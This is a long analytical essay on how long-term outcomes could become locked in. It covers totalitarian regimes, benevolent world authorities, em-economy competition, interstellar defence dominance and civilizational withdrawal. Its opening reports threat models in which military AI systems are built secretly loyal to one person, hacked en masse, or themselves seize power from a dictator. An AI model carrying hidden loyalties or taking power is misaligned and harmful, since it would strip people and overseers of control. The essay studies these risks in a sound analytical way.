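Past dictators needed many people to help them take power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group could use AI to seize power. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) describes three ways in which someone could gain control of enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A government might build the systems to obey its leader even when the leader breaks the law. Developers might make them secretly loyal to one person or company, and the systems could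 pass that loyalty on to their successors. Or an attacker might hack many of them at once. The force could be small, since a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Governments currently gain from healthy and productive citizens, who pay more taxes and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the work, governments would have much less reason to keep citizens healthy and productive. Elections might continue, but Hadshar suggests that technology could change so fast between them that voters would have little influence.

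She also gives reasons to doubt that this will happen. Mature democracies almost never have coups, powerful people would resist losing their positions, and competition between AI companies might give many people access to equally capable systems. Even a group that took over one government would still be far from controlling the world.

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but gives stable totalitarianism a lower priority because it would require several unlikely steps. The two differ because a small group could hold nearly all power without terrorising anyone or keeping that power for long.

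### How likely a lasting totalitarian regime is

Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admits that this figure involves guesswork, but also estimates how it would change under specific conditions. It drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 percent if only one country remains. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, his estimate is 3 percent with parents free to decide how to use it, and 10 percent with extensive government regulation.

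These numbers are hard to reconcile with the rest of his chapter. If the risk is 5 percent overall and 25 percent when only one country remains, the chance of reaching that point can be no more than 20 percent. Yet Caplan also writes that a world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means a probability above one half, and a world government means a single country, his overall estimate should be more than 12.5 percent. His claims could be consistent if he meant a world government whose members remained nominally independent.

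An 80,000 Hours article estimates the risk over roughly the next century at about 0.3 percent by multiplying three probabilities: a 25 percent chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25 percent chance that someone will then attempt it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt will succeed. *David Althaus's Shortform* reports that the article's estimate was once about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundred times lower. Althaus thought the chance that a totalitarian regime would control a substantial part of humanity's future was considerably higher than that. These estimates are better evidence of what their authors consider important than of how large the risk is.

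### Weaknesses that would remain

People under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news, because criticism can look like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. During Mao's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated their harvests, and the resulting famine killed about 30 million people. Sensors could measure harvests without relying on frightened officials, but people who knew they were constantly watched would have every reason to feign loyalty. The ruler might have enormous amounts of data and still not know who would join a rebellion.

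This weakness matters more over long periods, because the regime would have to recognise every serious danger in time. Caplan thinks totalitarian governments are worse than others at foreseeing disasters, but sometimes better at dealing with those they take seriously. Stalin developed nuclear weapons very quickly by giving them priority over everything else.

A poor economy might also threaten the regime. Djuve and colleagues find that low incomes and slow growth make regimes more likely to break down, and that low incomes are strongly associated with popular uprisings. Stalin and Mao show that enough terror can overcome this threat, at least for a few decades.

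A dictator who replaced human guards with machines would have to trust the machines not to seize power themselves. In a discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for the AI to do the same, because few humans would be able to control it. A dictator with human guards could have rival security services watch each other. Machines could also watch each other, but this would help little if they all had the same hidden fault. If the machines took over, the dictator's regime would end, but the population might still be unable to remove its rulers.

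### Power and doctrine

A monopoly of force is more likely to last than the doctrine that first justified it. Whoever holds the monopoly can use it to stop others from acquiring weapons, but a doctrine lasts only if people or machines keep believing it and interpreting it the same way. Leaders who sacrifice power for doctrine are also less likely to remain leaders. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, but it abandoned much of Mao's economic programme within a few years of his death. Caplan observes that totalitarian leaders tend to shift their attention from remaking human nature to staying in control.

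A totalitarian regime might also stop using terror. Forethought points out that if rulers could design the next generation to be loyal, they would not need to watch or threaten it. Caplan expects that drugs or genetic engineering could make such a regime less violent, because people would want to do what the government asked. The secret police, the camps and the official creed could then disappear while the same group, or its chosen heirs, kept sole control of every weapon.

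## A benevolent world authority

A group that controlled every weapon could also use its power well. It could stop wars, ban the most dangerous technologies, and otherwise let people live as they liked. Such an authority might end the time of perils without making anyone miserable. But it could probably use the same means as a tyranny to stay in power for as long, so its founders' mistakes might last as long too.

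### The case for a single authority

Bostrom's case rests on problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. Besides arms races, he lists a race to colonize space that would use up resources everyone could have shared, and a winner-takes-all contest for some decisive technology. The winner of that contest might become a singleton, but he thinks one created beforehand could share the gains more equally.

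*The Future of Human Evolution*, another of his papers, adds the danger that competition might favour beings whose lives contain little of value. If joyless workers multiplied by 3 percent a year and everyone else by 2 percent, two groups of equal size would become unequal, with the workers ahead by about 17,000 to 1 after a thousand years. A singleton could change which ways of life competition favours, for example by imposing a tax that slowed the workers' growth by one percentage point and so kept the groups equal. This assumes that the authority can tell which ways of life are worth protecting, that it acts before the workers become too powerful, and that no territory escapes the tax.

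In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a wise singleton, meaning one that is patient and alert to existential risks, would need no more than today's technology to reach an extremely good future. It could postpone dangerous inventions while it looked for safe ways to become wiser. He assumes that the singleton has no opponents. The argument shows how much coordination could achieve, but gives no reason to expect that a real authority would be wise.

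If the singleton were a machine, its builders would also have to give it a goal. Bostrom considers telling it to do whatever is morally right, since it might understand morality better than they do. If it could not find out what was right, it would shut down or do what humanity would want on reflection, according to Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a summary of Bostrom's book.

### What humanity would want on reflection

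The idea of using humanity's considered wishes comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that the first superintelligent machine should start from what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". For example, if Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in an obvious sense he wants box B. The machine would model how everyone's wishes would change with more knowledge, thought and contact with other people, and would act where the resulting wishes agreed.

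Yudkowsky's proposed machine would be more cautious about causing things than about preventing them. If our distant descendants would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we could not understand, he thinks the machine should stop people from destroying all the cheesecakes, but not fill anyone's life with them. It would shut down if human wishes proved too unpredictable or contradictory.

Yudkowsky prefers this to a list of moral principles because any list would leave out most of what people care about. A machine told only to keep people safe, for example, might take away their freedom. He also asks what advice programmers should give to a rival team whose values they hate. Telling the rivals to adopt the programmers' values would be useless, but the programmers might persuade them to look beyond their present opinions and include everyone in the calculation. Yudkowsky thinks the programmers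 should follow the same advice.

The proposal assumes that engineers can make a machine pursue this goal exactly, that the machine can predict people's considered wishes, and that those wishes largely agree. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values never converge as one of the proposal's main problems. The reading guide *Superintelligence 23* cites a similar doubt from the mathematician Olle Häggström. Agreement might not be enough either. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80 percent of people would become more selfish on reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20 percent. He would not adjust the method to prevent this, because the programmers would then be deciding for everyone.

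### Fixing outcomes, fixing rules and allowing repeal

How long a benevolent authority lasts, and what lasts with it, depends on what its founders make permanent. They could fix outcomes, such as a shared religion and equal incomes, or fix only a few basic rules and let people do what they liked within them. They could instead give people the power to dissolve the authority.

An authority that fixes outcomes would have a reason to resist any change that threatened them. A civilization could remain under it for a million years if its records stayed intact, its machines stayed under its control and its defences held. Any error in the chosen outcomes would then persist as well.

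An authority that fixes only basic rules could be just as permanent while the societies under it kept changing. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "meta-utopia" in which many communities pursue different ideals, anyone may leave their community, and no community may impose its ideals on another. If such rules held forever, civilization would remain within a closed set of states, but could still move among a great many of them.

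Even basic rules have large consequences. In Yudkowsky's example, a tolerant-sounding rule that people may do whatever they like with their own computers would allow someone to create conscious beings and torture them. Someone must also decide who counts as an individual, and whether infants should have their present wishes granted or grow up first. Yudkowsky therefore objects to starting with a system that gives each person their own wish. Humanity could move to such a system later by collective decision, but once in it, people might have no way to change the rules that connect them.

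Suppose instead that a world constitution allows its own repeal by a two-thirds vote once a century. If each vote has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the constitution has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, chance of lasting 10,000 years. Its chance of lasting a million years is effectively zero. By the 1 percent standard, it would be absorbing over a million years only if the chance of repeal were no more than about one in a million per vote.

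A constitution that people have the right to repeal could still last forever. If people grew more attached to it, so that the 1 percent chance of repeal halved every century, the constitution would have about a 98 percent chance of lasting forever. Repeal might also change less than it seems to. France is on its fifth republic, and voters who repealed a world constitution could likewise adopt another, even on the same day.

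The voters might also use their power to abolish future votes. If there were a 1 percent chance each century of repeal and a 0.5 percent chance that a majority would make the constitution permanent, one in three such constitutions would eventually become permanent. The founders could prevent this only by barring any vote from removing the right to repeal, so an authority that people can always dissolve must have at least one rule that they cannot change while it lasts.

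Yudkowsky's proposal begins with a machine that can end its own authority. He hopes it would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", after which people would increasingly decide by direct vote. If humanity's considered wish were to have no such machine, it would replace itself or shut down. But he guesses that its successor would have a bill of rights, which might bind every later system even if people changed their minds. He refuses to write one himself because he expects he would get at least three rights in ten wrong.

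### Corruption and sincere error

A benevolent world authority may still come under the control of bad rulers. People who want power have more reason to seek control of a world government than of any smaller one, and Bostrom warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. Even a tiny risk of capture per century would add up over a million years, and the new rulers would probably not give up power.

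Yudkowsky proposes separating the power to stop the machine from the power to direct it in the period before it takes control. Programmers could switch it off but never adjust its decisions in their favour. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. These limits would reduce what a corrupt programmer could gain, but they offer no protection after the machine has taken control, because Yudkowsky thinks there must come a point when nobody can call it back.

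A judge might also reject a good future. Yudkowsky points out that most American opponents of slavery in 1800 would have been repelled by interracial marriage in 2000, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake. An authority that preserved the best opinions of 1800 would have preserved that prejudice. A well-meaning authority founded today might likewise enforce something that later generations would have learned to condemn.

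His proposal tries to avoid this by having the machine predict which rules people would come to hate and change them in advance. This is better than making present opinions permanent, but it relies on the machine to predict how moral views would develop. The right to repeal relies on the voters instead, and would not help if they had grown up under the mistake and saw nothing wrong with it.

### Stagnation and despotism

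Hanson worries that a world government would stagnate. A reader of his blog, Overcoming Bias, compares fifteenth-century China, which had one government, with Europe, whose competing states eventually overtook China. Bostrom points out that rival states also help people whose own state goes wrong, because some can emigrate and foreign inventions gradually reach the rest. People under a bad singleton would have nowhere to emigrate to and no foreign inventions to benefit from.

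He replies that a good singleton could deliberately maintain a variety of societies and need not resemble a large human bureaucracy. If one region tried a better school system, others could copy it. But no region could try a different world constitution, so this variety would protect people better from bad local policies than from flaws in the global rules.

Readers of Overcoming Bias have also discussed whether a world government might destroy humanity in a passing mood, as a person might commit suicide. One reader applied a human suicide rate of 13.42 per 100,000 a year to a world government and calculated a 26.1 percent chance that it would survive 10,000 years, though the analogy is loose. Another replied that political moods drift gradually, and that an extreme one would have to last through several elections. Others said that war between states is the greater danger, and that a world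 government would remove it.

In his book *Dark Skies*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that colonies on other worlds would grow apart from Earth and could easily attack it. *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* reports his conclusion that such threats could encourage the despotism he fears, a totalitarian government of the whole Earth. He wants more political unity and arms control, but not a world government of the usual kind, according to Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023).

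In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford takes the danger seriously but thinks better institutions could reduce it. He suggests strengthening the United Nations or founding a World Space Agency, and eventually governing Earth and its colonies as federations. In a federation, member governments keep some powers that the central government cannot take away, which makes despotism harder but also weakens the guarantee of peace. Members strong enough to resist a tyrant could also defy the federal government, as eleven American states did in 1861, and turn away inspectors looking for forbidden weapons.

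### Viatopia and the long reflection

If any permanent arrangement might be mistaken, a civilization could aim for a temporary one instead. MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, calls this "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a teenager who does not know what career to choose but knows a good education will help. He distrusts plans for a final utopia because past generations designed many that now look terrible, and he doubts that solving urgent problems one at a time would give enough guidance during rapid change.

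Under MacAskill's exact definition, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society with a 60 percent chance of a best feasible outcome and a 40 percent chance of extinction would therefore qualify, if extinction had a value of zero. His provisional list of a viatopia's features, however, includes very low catastrophic risk, along with material abundance, the ability to avoid war, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win.

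MacAskill and Ord earlier proposed one version of viatopia, the long reflection, in which humanity makes itself safe and then debates what the best society would be. MacAskill now thinks superintelligent machines might make this quick, so he does not require viatopia to last long. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggests instead that society should never settle on a final answer.

Keeping options open requires some stability, and MacAskill wants viatopian institutions that nobody can easily overturn. A long reflection would also need some way to stop any group from seizing power, releasing an unstoppable weapon or leaving to claim other star systems before the debate ended. Whoever could do this everywhere would have many of a singleton's powers. They might also decide when the debate was over, and a ruler who liked the interim arrangements could keep extending them by saying that people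 needed more time to think.

Critics also doubt that the debate would succeed. In comments on MacAskill's essay, Wei Dai argues that people disagree about which arguments are better, and that most lack the ability or philosophical training to reflect well on their values. David Mathers asks why people who are bad at designing utopias should be better at designing viatopias. He also notes that the essay does not mention concentrated power or wealth.

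Another commenter, Simon, suggests that markets might work better. Governments would prevent any one superintelligence from dominating and would tax activities that harm others, and a good future would emerge without anyone designing it. He appeals to theorems in economics about markets without such failures. Ord replies that these theorems show only that markets reach a point where nobody can gain unless someone else loses, not that they maximise welfare. One person might still flourish while eight billion are miserable, so a good result could require a massive redistribution first. Simon agrees that redistribution matters, but thinks existing institutions might be able to provide it.

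His proposal still requires governments strong enough to break up monopolies and collect taxes from superintelligent machines. If a single world government did this, it could be captured like any other. With rival governments, people would have somewhere else to go, and one government's mistake need not affect everyone. Simon also suggests preserving different types of civilization and arranging their competition so that those with happier members do better. Without a common authority, however, the rivals would have to keep to that arrangement voluntarily, even when one could gain by making its people work harder or building more weapons.

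## Permanent competition or division among many powers

If no world authority ever forms, many independent powers could share the future indefinitely in a multipolar world. They might compete so hard that everyone who works for a living earns only enough to survive. This competition would persist because anyone who stopped would lose out to those who continued. Or the powers might be unable to conquer one another. Each could then keep its territory and live as it liked, and the division would last because nobody would gain by attacking.

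### How copying lowers wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if engineers learned to scan a human brain and run it as software before they could design an equally capable mind from scratch. He called these digital minds uploads, and later ems, short for emulations. An upload would think and work like the person it came from, but engineers could copy it as fast as factories could build computers to run the copies, and the copies would need no upbringing or training.

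Suppose a digital contract lawyer earns $20 an hour, and the computer that runs her costs $1 an hour, including power and cooling. A copy of her would earn $19 an hour more than it cost to run, so investors would lend it the money to buy its hardware. If she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, she may well agree to be copied. The copy then competes with her for work, and the wage drops slightly. At $10 an hour, another copy would still earn $9 more than it cost to run, so the copying continues until the wage is about $1. If better hardware later cuts the running cost to 10 cents, copying resumes until the wage is about 10 cents.

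Total income can rise as the wage falls. If quadrupling the number of lawyers halved the wage, the wage would reach $1, a twentieth of its original level, when there were 400 times as many lawyers. Together they would earn 20 times as much as before.

Hanson argues that only a few lawyers would have to agree to this, provided they are too numerous to conspire to keep wages up. Their copies would take the work, and lawyers who held out for $20 would lose their jobs.

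Hanson developed the argument in *The Age of Em* (2016). He predicts that almost all wages would fall to no more than about four times the hardware cost once 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs and engineers had found 1,000 useful ways to adjust their minds. The lawyer in the example would earn at most about $4. Caplan's review on Bet On It, *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, quotes two conditions from the book: enough digital minds must be willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and they must not have organised to limit competition among themselves. Talent would not protect anyone's wage, because the most talented mind would be as easy to copy as any other.

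Subsistence would not necessarily mean misery. Hanson points out that digital workers need not feel hunger, pain or sickness, and could spend their free time in beautiful virtual worlds. But they would have little free time, because he expects them to work perhaps 12 hours of every day they experience.

Most humans lived near subsistence before the industrial era. Bostrom explains that incomes have since risen because economies grew faster than populations. When he wrote in 2009, the world economy had been growing by about 3 percent a year and the population by just over 1 percent. A gap of two percentage points makes the average person about seven times richer in a century. But this gap exists only because parents want few children, and Bostrom notes that evolution has not had time to adapt human preferences to modern conditions. Caplan, who finds many of Hanson's other claims overconfident,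 calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans but accepts that it would apply once people could copy minds like software.

Human workers would be worse off than digital ones, because $1 an hour might pay for a computer but not for a person's food. The research organisation Epoch AI makes a related argument in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. If production depends on a scarce resource that investment cannot quickly expand, each additional worker adds less output than the last, and human wages could fall below the cost of staying alive.

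### Why nobody can leave alone

A digital lawyer who wanted an easier life could refuse to work for $1 an hour, but a copy of someone else would then take her place. People who live on investments would face slower pressure. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and both earn 10 percent a year on it. The first reinvests everything, while the second spends a tenth of its earnings on art, holidays and children, so its wealth grows by 9 percent a year. After *t* years, the first group is (1.10/1.09)ᵗ times as rich as the second.

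| Years | Thrifty group's wealth compared with the other's | Other group's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal | 50% |
| 100 | 2.5 times | 29% |
| 250 | 10 times | 9% |
| 500 | 96 times | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9,300 times | 0.01% |

The group that spends more never becomes poorer. If growth could continue at this rate for 500 years, the group would end up about five billion billion times richer than it started. Its falling share of wealth matters only if relative wealth determines something important, such as who wins a war, who can buy land and energy, or whose values most minds have. Growth cannot continue at this rate for that long, so the final gap would depend on when growth stopped, and whoever was ahead then would own most of the wealth.

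The group could stop its share from shrinking by giving up its art and holidays, or by persuading its rival to take holidays too. Acting alone, it could not keep both its share and its way of life.

### What selection might remove

Hanson expects selection to favour whatever earns a family of copies the highest long-run financial return. Uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would own a shrinking share of the world's wealth. So would uploads who copied themselves too freely, since they would become numerous for a while but lose money on copies that earned less than they cost. Leisure would survive to the extent that it made workers more productive. Raising children would usually be a poor investment, because copying a trained adult would be far cheaper.

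Attitudes to death would change as well. Suppose a copy could attempt a venture that might pay off enormously but would probably fail, leaving it without money or a computer to run on. Some people would regard that outcome as death and refuse. Others would see it as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, since the original would live on. Hanson thinks selection would favour the second group. The change could be quick because lenders would seek out people who already had profitable values instead of waiting for such values to evolve.

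Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that even more could disappear. Humour, music and play may have evolved partly because they advertised abilities that were hard to fake. If digital minds could prove their abilities with less effort, these activities might become a waste of resources. Minds might also buy their abilities from specialists, as a company hires outside accountants. They could start with arithmetic and go on to language, planning and eventually the choice of goals. If the most efficient arrangement of these parts was not conscious, competition would still favour it, and the result could be a highly intelligent and complex civilization in which nobody experienced anything.

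This argument shows that competition would not preserve consciousness for its own sake, but it does not show that consciousness is inefficient. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith (2025) calls it an open question whether any mind that can model and reflect on itself would be conscious. If so, even the fiercest competition would leave plenty of conscious beings. He is less hopeful about pleasure, and doubts that competitors would have reason to be kind to the weak. He also says that beings who cared only about power would still need advanced science and spacecraft, and might be as varied as the species in an ecosystem. People with mixed feelings about nature might feel similarly about such a world.

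### Whether other values can keep up

Some competition, such as an arms race, leaves every participant worse off than an agreement would. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will make many such agreements possible.

Agreements are less useful if some values give their holders an inherent advantage. Many people assume that no values do, because anyone can copy a successful strategy. In the example above, the group that loves art could reinvest everything now and spend it on art later. It would then grow as fast as a group that cared only about growth. Carlsmith calls this view the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

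Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. He imagines "locusts", beings that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else wouldn't do that, and couldn't bargain with the locusts to stop, because burning galaxies is what the locusts want. People with good values might also be at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie, need to protect fragile humans, or take time to think before acting.

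He concedes that he chose the locusts' values to make the problem as hard as possible. A real contest might never produce anything like them. But he also sees a general pressure toward such values, because anyone who values power for its own sake will tend to gather more of it.

A patient group that postpones its art for 500 years will begin to lose ground once it starts spending on art. If the competition never ends, the group has to postpone its art forever, and will behave exactly like one that never wanted any. Patient investors can therefore preserve their values indefinitely, but can act on them only if they can someday keep what they own without continuing to grow.

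### Owners, taxes and limits on copying

Low wages would not make everyone poor. Hanson argues that total wealth would rise as wages fell, so people who owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads could stop working and still get richer. He expects the economy to double in less than a month. If it doubled every month and a person's investments doubled every two months, after a year the investments would be worth 64 times as much, but their share of the world's wealth would have shrunk to a 64th of what it was. Hanson describes the descendants of such people as "a rich but marginalized lineage".

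They would stay rich only if the uploads respected their property. Hanson compares them to retirees today, whom younger people rarely kill or rob. In his earlier article, he argues that short people do not kill all the tall people because some other group might be next, and because the short and the tall are friends, colleagues and trading partners. He therefore recommends letting uploads live among ordinary people instead of segregating them. These are good reasons to expect peace for generations, but they offer less assurance over a million years, because owners who could neither fight nor earn a competitive wage might never recover from a single confiscation.

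Governments could also tax copying and compensate the people who lost their wages. Hanson prefers this to a ban, and he expects that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would permit uploads. Even a worldwide ban might not stop people from making copies in secret. If 1,000 hidden copies doubled every month, there would be more than a billion after 20 months.

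But hidden copies would need electricity. Hanson describes a possible upload with a body 7 millimetres tall that thinks about 260 times as fast as a human and uses 16 watts. A thousand of these would use 16 kilowatts, about as much as half a dozen kitchen ovens, and would be hard to find. A billion would use 16 gigawatts, the output of about 16 large nuclear reactors. Inspectors who missed a secret population when it was small could still notice it before it grew large enough to affect wages worldwide, though more efficient hardware would make this harder.

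### How long competition at subsistence could last

Hanson suggests that the age of ems might last only a year or two, extrapolating roughly from the foraging, farming and industrial eras, although an em running 1,000 times faster than a human would experience this as one or two thousand years. The age could end when engineers learned to design minds from scratch or to redesign scanned ones, and he finds it hard to predict what would come next. His argument about wages could still apply afterwards, because any worker that needs an income and can be copied cheaply could face the same competition, whether or not it came from a brain scan.

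Fast copying would also make it harder for workers to escape subsistence by luck. After the Black Death, European labourers earned higher wages for generations, partly because it takes many years to raise new workers. If a disaster doubled the wages of digital workers, factories could supply enough copies to bring wages back down within weeks.

These forces act on individuals who try to live differently, but they would not prevent a change that affected all the competitors together, such as a treaty to limit copying or a victory by one of them. A winner could emerge as in the growth example, where the thrifty group owns 99 percent of the wealth after 500 years. If its members act together, they can probably impose their will on everyone else, which would make them a singleton. If they are rivals who happen to share a love of growth, they keep competing with each other.

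There might also be no best competitor. Carlsmith observes that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. If one power could defeat a second, the second could defeat a third, and the third could defeat the first, the lead might keep passing from one power to another. Competition would then resemble a closed set of states, because it would continue whichever power led.

To meet the million-year standard, the competition would need almost no chance of ending in a victory or a general agreement. That is unlikely when the powers are constantly looking for ways to defeat each other, at least while there are still weapons to invent. Competition at subsistence is therefore more likely to be metastable, unless something prevents conquest.

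### Territory that nobody can take

In his Forethought essay on lasting influences, MacAskill considers defence dominance, a condition in which holding territory takes so many fewer resources than seizing it that conquest is not worthwhile. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers developed better weapons. But if defenders still had a large advantage when technology stopped advancing, that advantage could be permanent.

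MacAskill suggests that star systems might be this easy to defend. If so, the first division of space could determine who controlled most resources from then on. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would keep their power indefinitely. If a government auctioned the stars, the richest bidders at the time would get the same advantage. A carefully designed allocation system might be fairer, but any mistake in it could also last.

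Defence dominance would remove much of the pressure towards subsistence. A power could spend its income on art and still keep its stars, however fast its neighbours grew. Patient investors could eventually start spending safely. Each power could still allow unlimited copying at home, so some territories might be full of workers on subsistence wages.

The same protection would also shield the worst regimes. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk points out that if a distant settlement began to inflict terrible suffering, its neighbours could not fight a just war to stop it.

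### What this assumes about war between the stars

The case for defence dominance rests on distance and physics, because nobody has fought a war between star systems. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) presents the argument that, in a war between galaxies, an invasion ship must carry fuel to brake on arrival because it cannot count on finding equipment there to help it slow down. The attacker must therefore spend energy accelerating that fuel at the start.

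Unlike a projectile meant to hit its target, a ship that must stop at its destination needs braking fuel, and the amount rises steeply with speed. If the ship's engine expels exhaust at 5 percent of the speed of light, stopping from 20 percent of the speed of light takes about 57 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrives. Stopping from 50 percent takes about 59,000 tonnes.

This argument gives a reason to think conquest would be hard, but an attacker who could not seize a star system might still be well able to ruin it. Another commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that defenders would have the advantage, because whoever reaches a resource first can protect it with a small fraction of the effort an attack would take. The same commenter accepts that the most efficient giant structures in space might be unable to dodge incoming weapons, in which case their owners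 would have to choose between efficiency and safety. Carlsmith says he often meets people who are confident that defence would dominate, and that their confidence surprises him.

Even for war in Earth orbit, military writers disagree about whether attackers have the advantage. Townsend, in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, argues that people are wrong to believe they do, while Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that advances in technology favour attackers. We can learn little from either view about war across many light years, but the dispute is a reason for caution in making claims about weapons that nobody has built.

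A high cost of attack may also deter an attacker less if they plan far ahead. Suppose the owners of a star system spend 1 percent of its output on defence for 1,000 years, and an attacker has to spend 100 times as much to overcome them. The attack would cost as much as the system produces in 1,000 years, which is a bad investment for a government that thinks in decades. But an attacker who captured the system intact and held it for a million years would get back a thousand times the cost. For conquest never to be profitable, defence must be even cheaper relative to attack, or an attack must destroy most of what the attacker hoped to gain.

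Some weapons might threaten everyone. Physicists have speculated that empty space could change into a more stable form, a process called vacuum decay, and that the change would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The commenter who favours defence dominance puts the chance that someone could trigger this at around 40 percent. The commenter treats it as a separate danger because it would not help an attacker gain territory, but it would still end the division of space. If a billion independent star systems could each trigger it, meeting the million-year standard would require each system to have less than about a 1 in 100 million billion chance of doing so per year.

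### Trade, revolution and union

Even if conquest were impossible, the powers could sell or give away territory. MacAskill allows for this, but expects the final division to depend heavily on the first one, since only powers that start with stars would have any to trade. How long the original borders lasted would depend on how often territory changed hands. If 1 in 10,000 star systems did so each century, about 63 percent would have changed hands at least once within a million years.

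Trade could also restore some of the advantage of thrift. A power that reinvested everything could keep buying stars from powers that spent more, until it owned nearly all of them. Unlike in open competition, though, its neighbours could refuse to sell and keep their territory without matching anyone's growth.

Revolutions could change a power from within. If each of 1,000 powers had a one in 100,000 chance per year of losing its government to an internal revolt, a revolution would happen somewhere about once a century, and each original government would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years. MacAskill suggests that each power could prevent this by having loyal machines enforce its constitution. A divided world might therefore contain many permanent regimes, each as secure against internal revolt as a singleton would be.

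A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, asks whether natural selection would continue among several immortal powers with conflicting values. It would if they could take territory from one another. If defenders could always hold their territory and nobody sold any, a power that valued growth could fill its own territory but could not replace anyone else. Selection could still operate inside each territory, or through ideas that spread between territories, so borders might stay the same while most of the inhabitants came to think alike.

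Whether such a division is permanent depends on how it is defined. Trade could erase the original borders, and revolutions could replace every original government. A division defined only as many powers, none of which can conquer the others, could survive both changes, so it is the more plausible candidate. It would still end if the powers chose to unite, perhaps under a treaty enforced by machines they all trusted, or if one power bought out the rest.

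Permanent competition or division might also never begin. If one country or alliance pulls far ahead of the rest, as MacAskill expects, it could claim other star systems before its rivals launched a ship. Its settlements would form a singleton for as long as they shared goals. If they came to disagree after becoming impossible to conquer, the singleton would divide, and nobody could reunite it by force.

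## Withdrawal: virtual worlds, transcension and long dormancy

A civilization whose territory nobody could take could ignore the rest of the universe. Its members might move into virtual worlds, retreat to the edge of a black hole, or sleep for a trillion years. Any of these would go further than choosing a stable life on one planet, because the civilization would no longer take part in outside events. Most proposals about withdrawal are attempts to solve the Fermi paradox by explaining why we see no aliens today. Such an explanation doesn't have to show that a withdrawn civilization would never come back.

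### Retreat into virtual worlds

The evolutionary psychologist Miller (2007), in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that intelligent aliens "just get addicted to computer games" rather than blowing themselves up. Animals cannot perceive their own reproductive success directly, so they evolved to seek cues that usually went with it, such as sweet food and attractive mates. Technology can supply these cues without the reproductive success. A soft drink tastes of fruit but contains no nutrients, and watching friends on television takes less effort than having some. Miller thinks such technology improves faster than people's resistance to it. He calls this the Great Temptation, and expects most intelligent species to die out gradually as they devote more to their pleasures and less to their children.

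His evidence is weak. He contrasts the cars and aeroplanes invented around 1900 with the patents granted in 2005, when the top recipients were electronics companies such as IBM, Canon and Sony. But a faster chip is as useful in a spacecraft as in a games console, so the patents do not show that people had lost interest in the physical world.

Miller also describes how the retreat would end. Some people would resist the temptation, partly because of inherited differences in personality, and their descendants would inherit the planet. This depends on how many of their children also resist. If resisters have four children per couple, their group grows every generation and eventually outnumbers everyone else if more than half of the children stay, but shrinks if fewer than half do. The retreat is temporary in both cases, because people who neglect to have children eventually die out or give way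 to people who have them.

Digital minds could avoid this problem, since they would not need children to replace them. Larrey and Puleio (2022), in *Transhumanism in a cosmic perspective*, discuss copying minds into computers as a possible solution to the Fermi paradox. They ask whether the change from biological to artificial minds could be a universal attractor, a state that every technological civilization approaches. Even if it is, artificial minds would not have to withdraw into virtual worlds, since they could also pilot spaceships.

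Minds in virtual worlds would still depend on physical machines. These machines need power, replacement parts and protection from asteroids and hostile visitors, and eventually they must all be moved away from a dying star. If the residents take turns doing this work, some of them are always outside, and any of them might decide not to go back in. If robots do it, they must be able to mine, build, travel and fight, which are the main abilities needed to spread through space.

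The residents would also have a reason to use those abilities, because more computing power could give them larger worlds, more companions and longer lives. A civilization whose members never looked outside might therefore keep sending robots to collect more matter, and from a distance it would look like any other expanding civilization. Retreating into virtual worlds would keep a civilization at home only if its members also stopped wanting more computing power.

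### The transcension hypothesis

In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart proposed that every sufficiently advanced civilization moves into "inner space". In his account, its machinery becomes ever smaller, denser and more efficient, until the civilization ends up in an environment like a black hole and perhaps leaves our universe.

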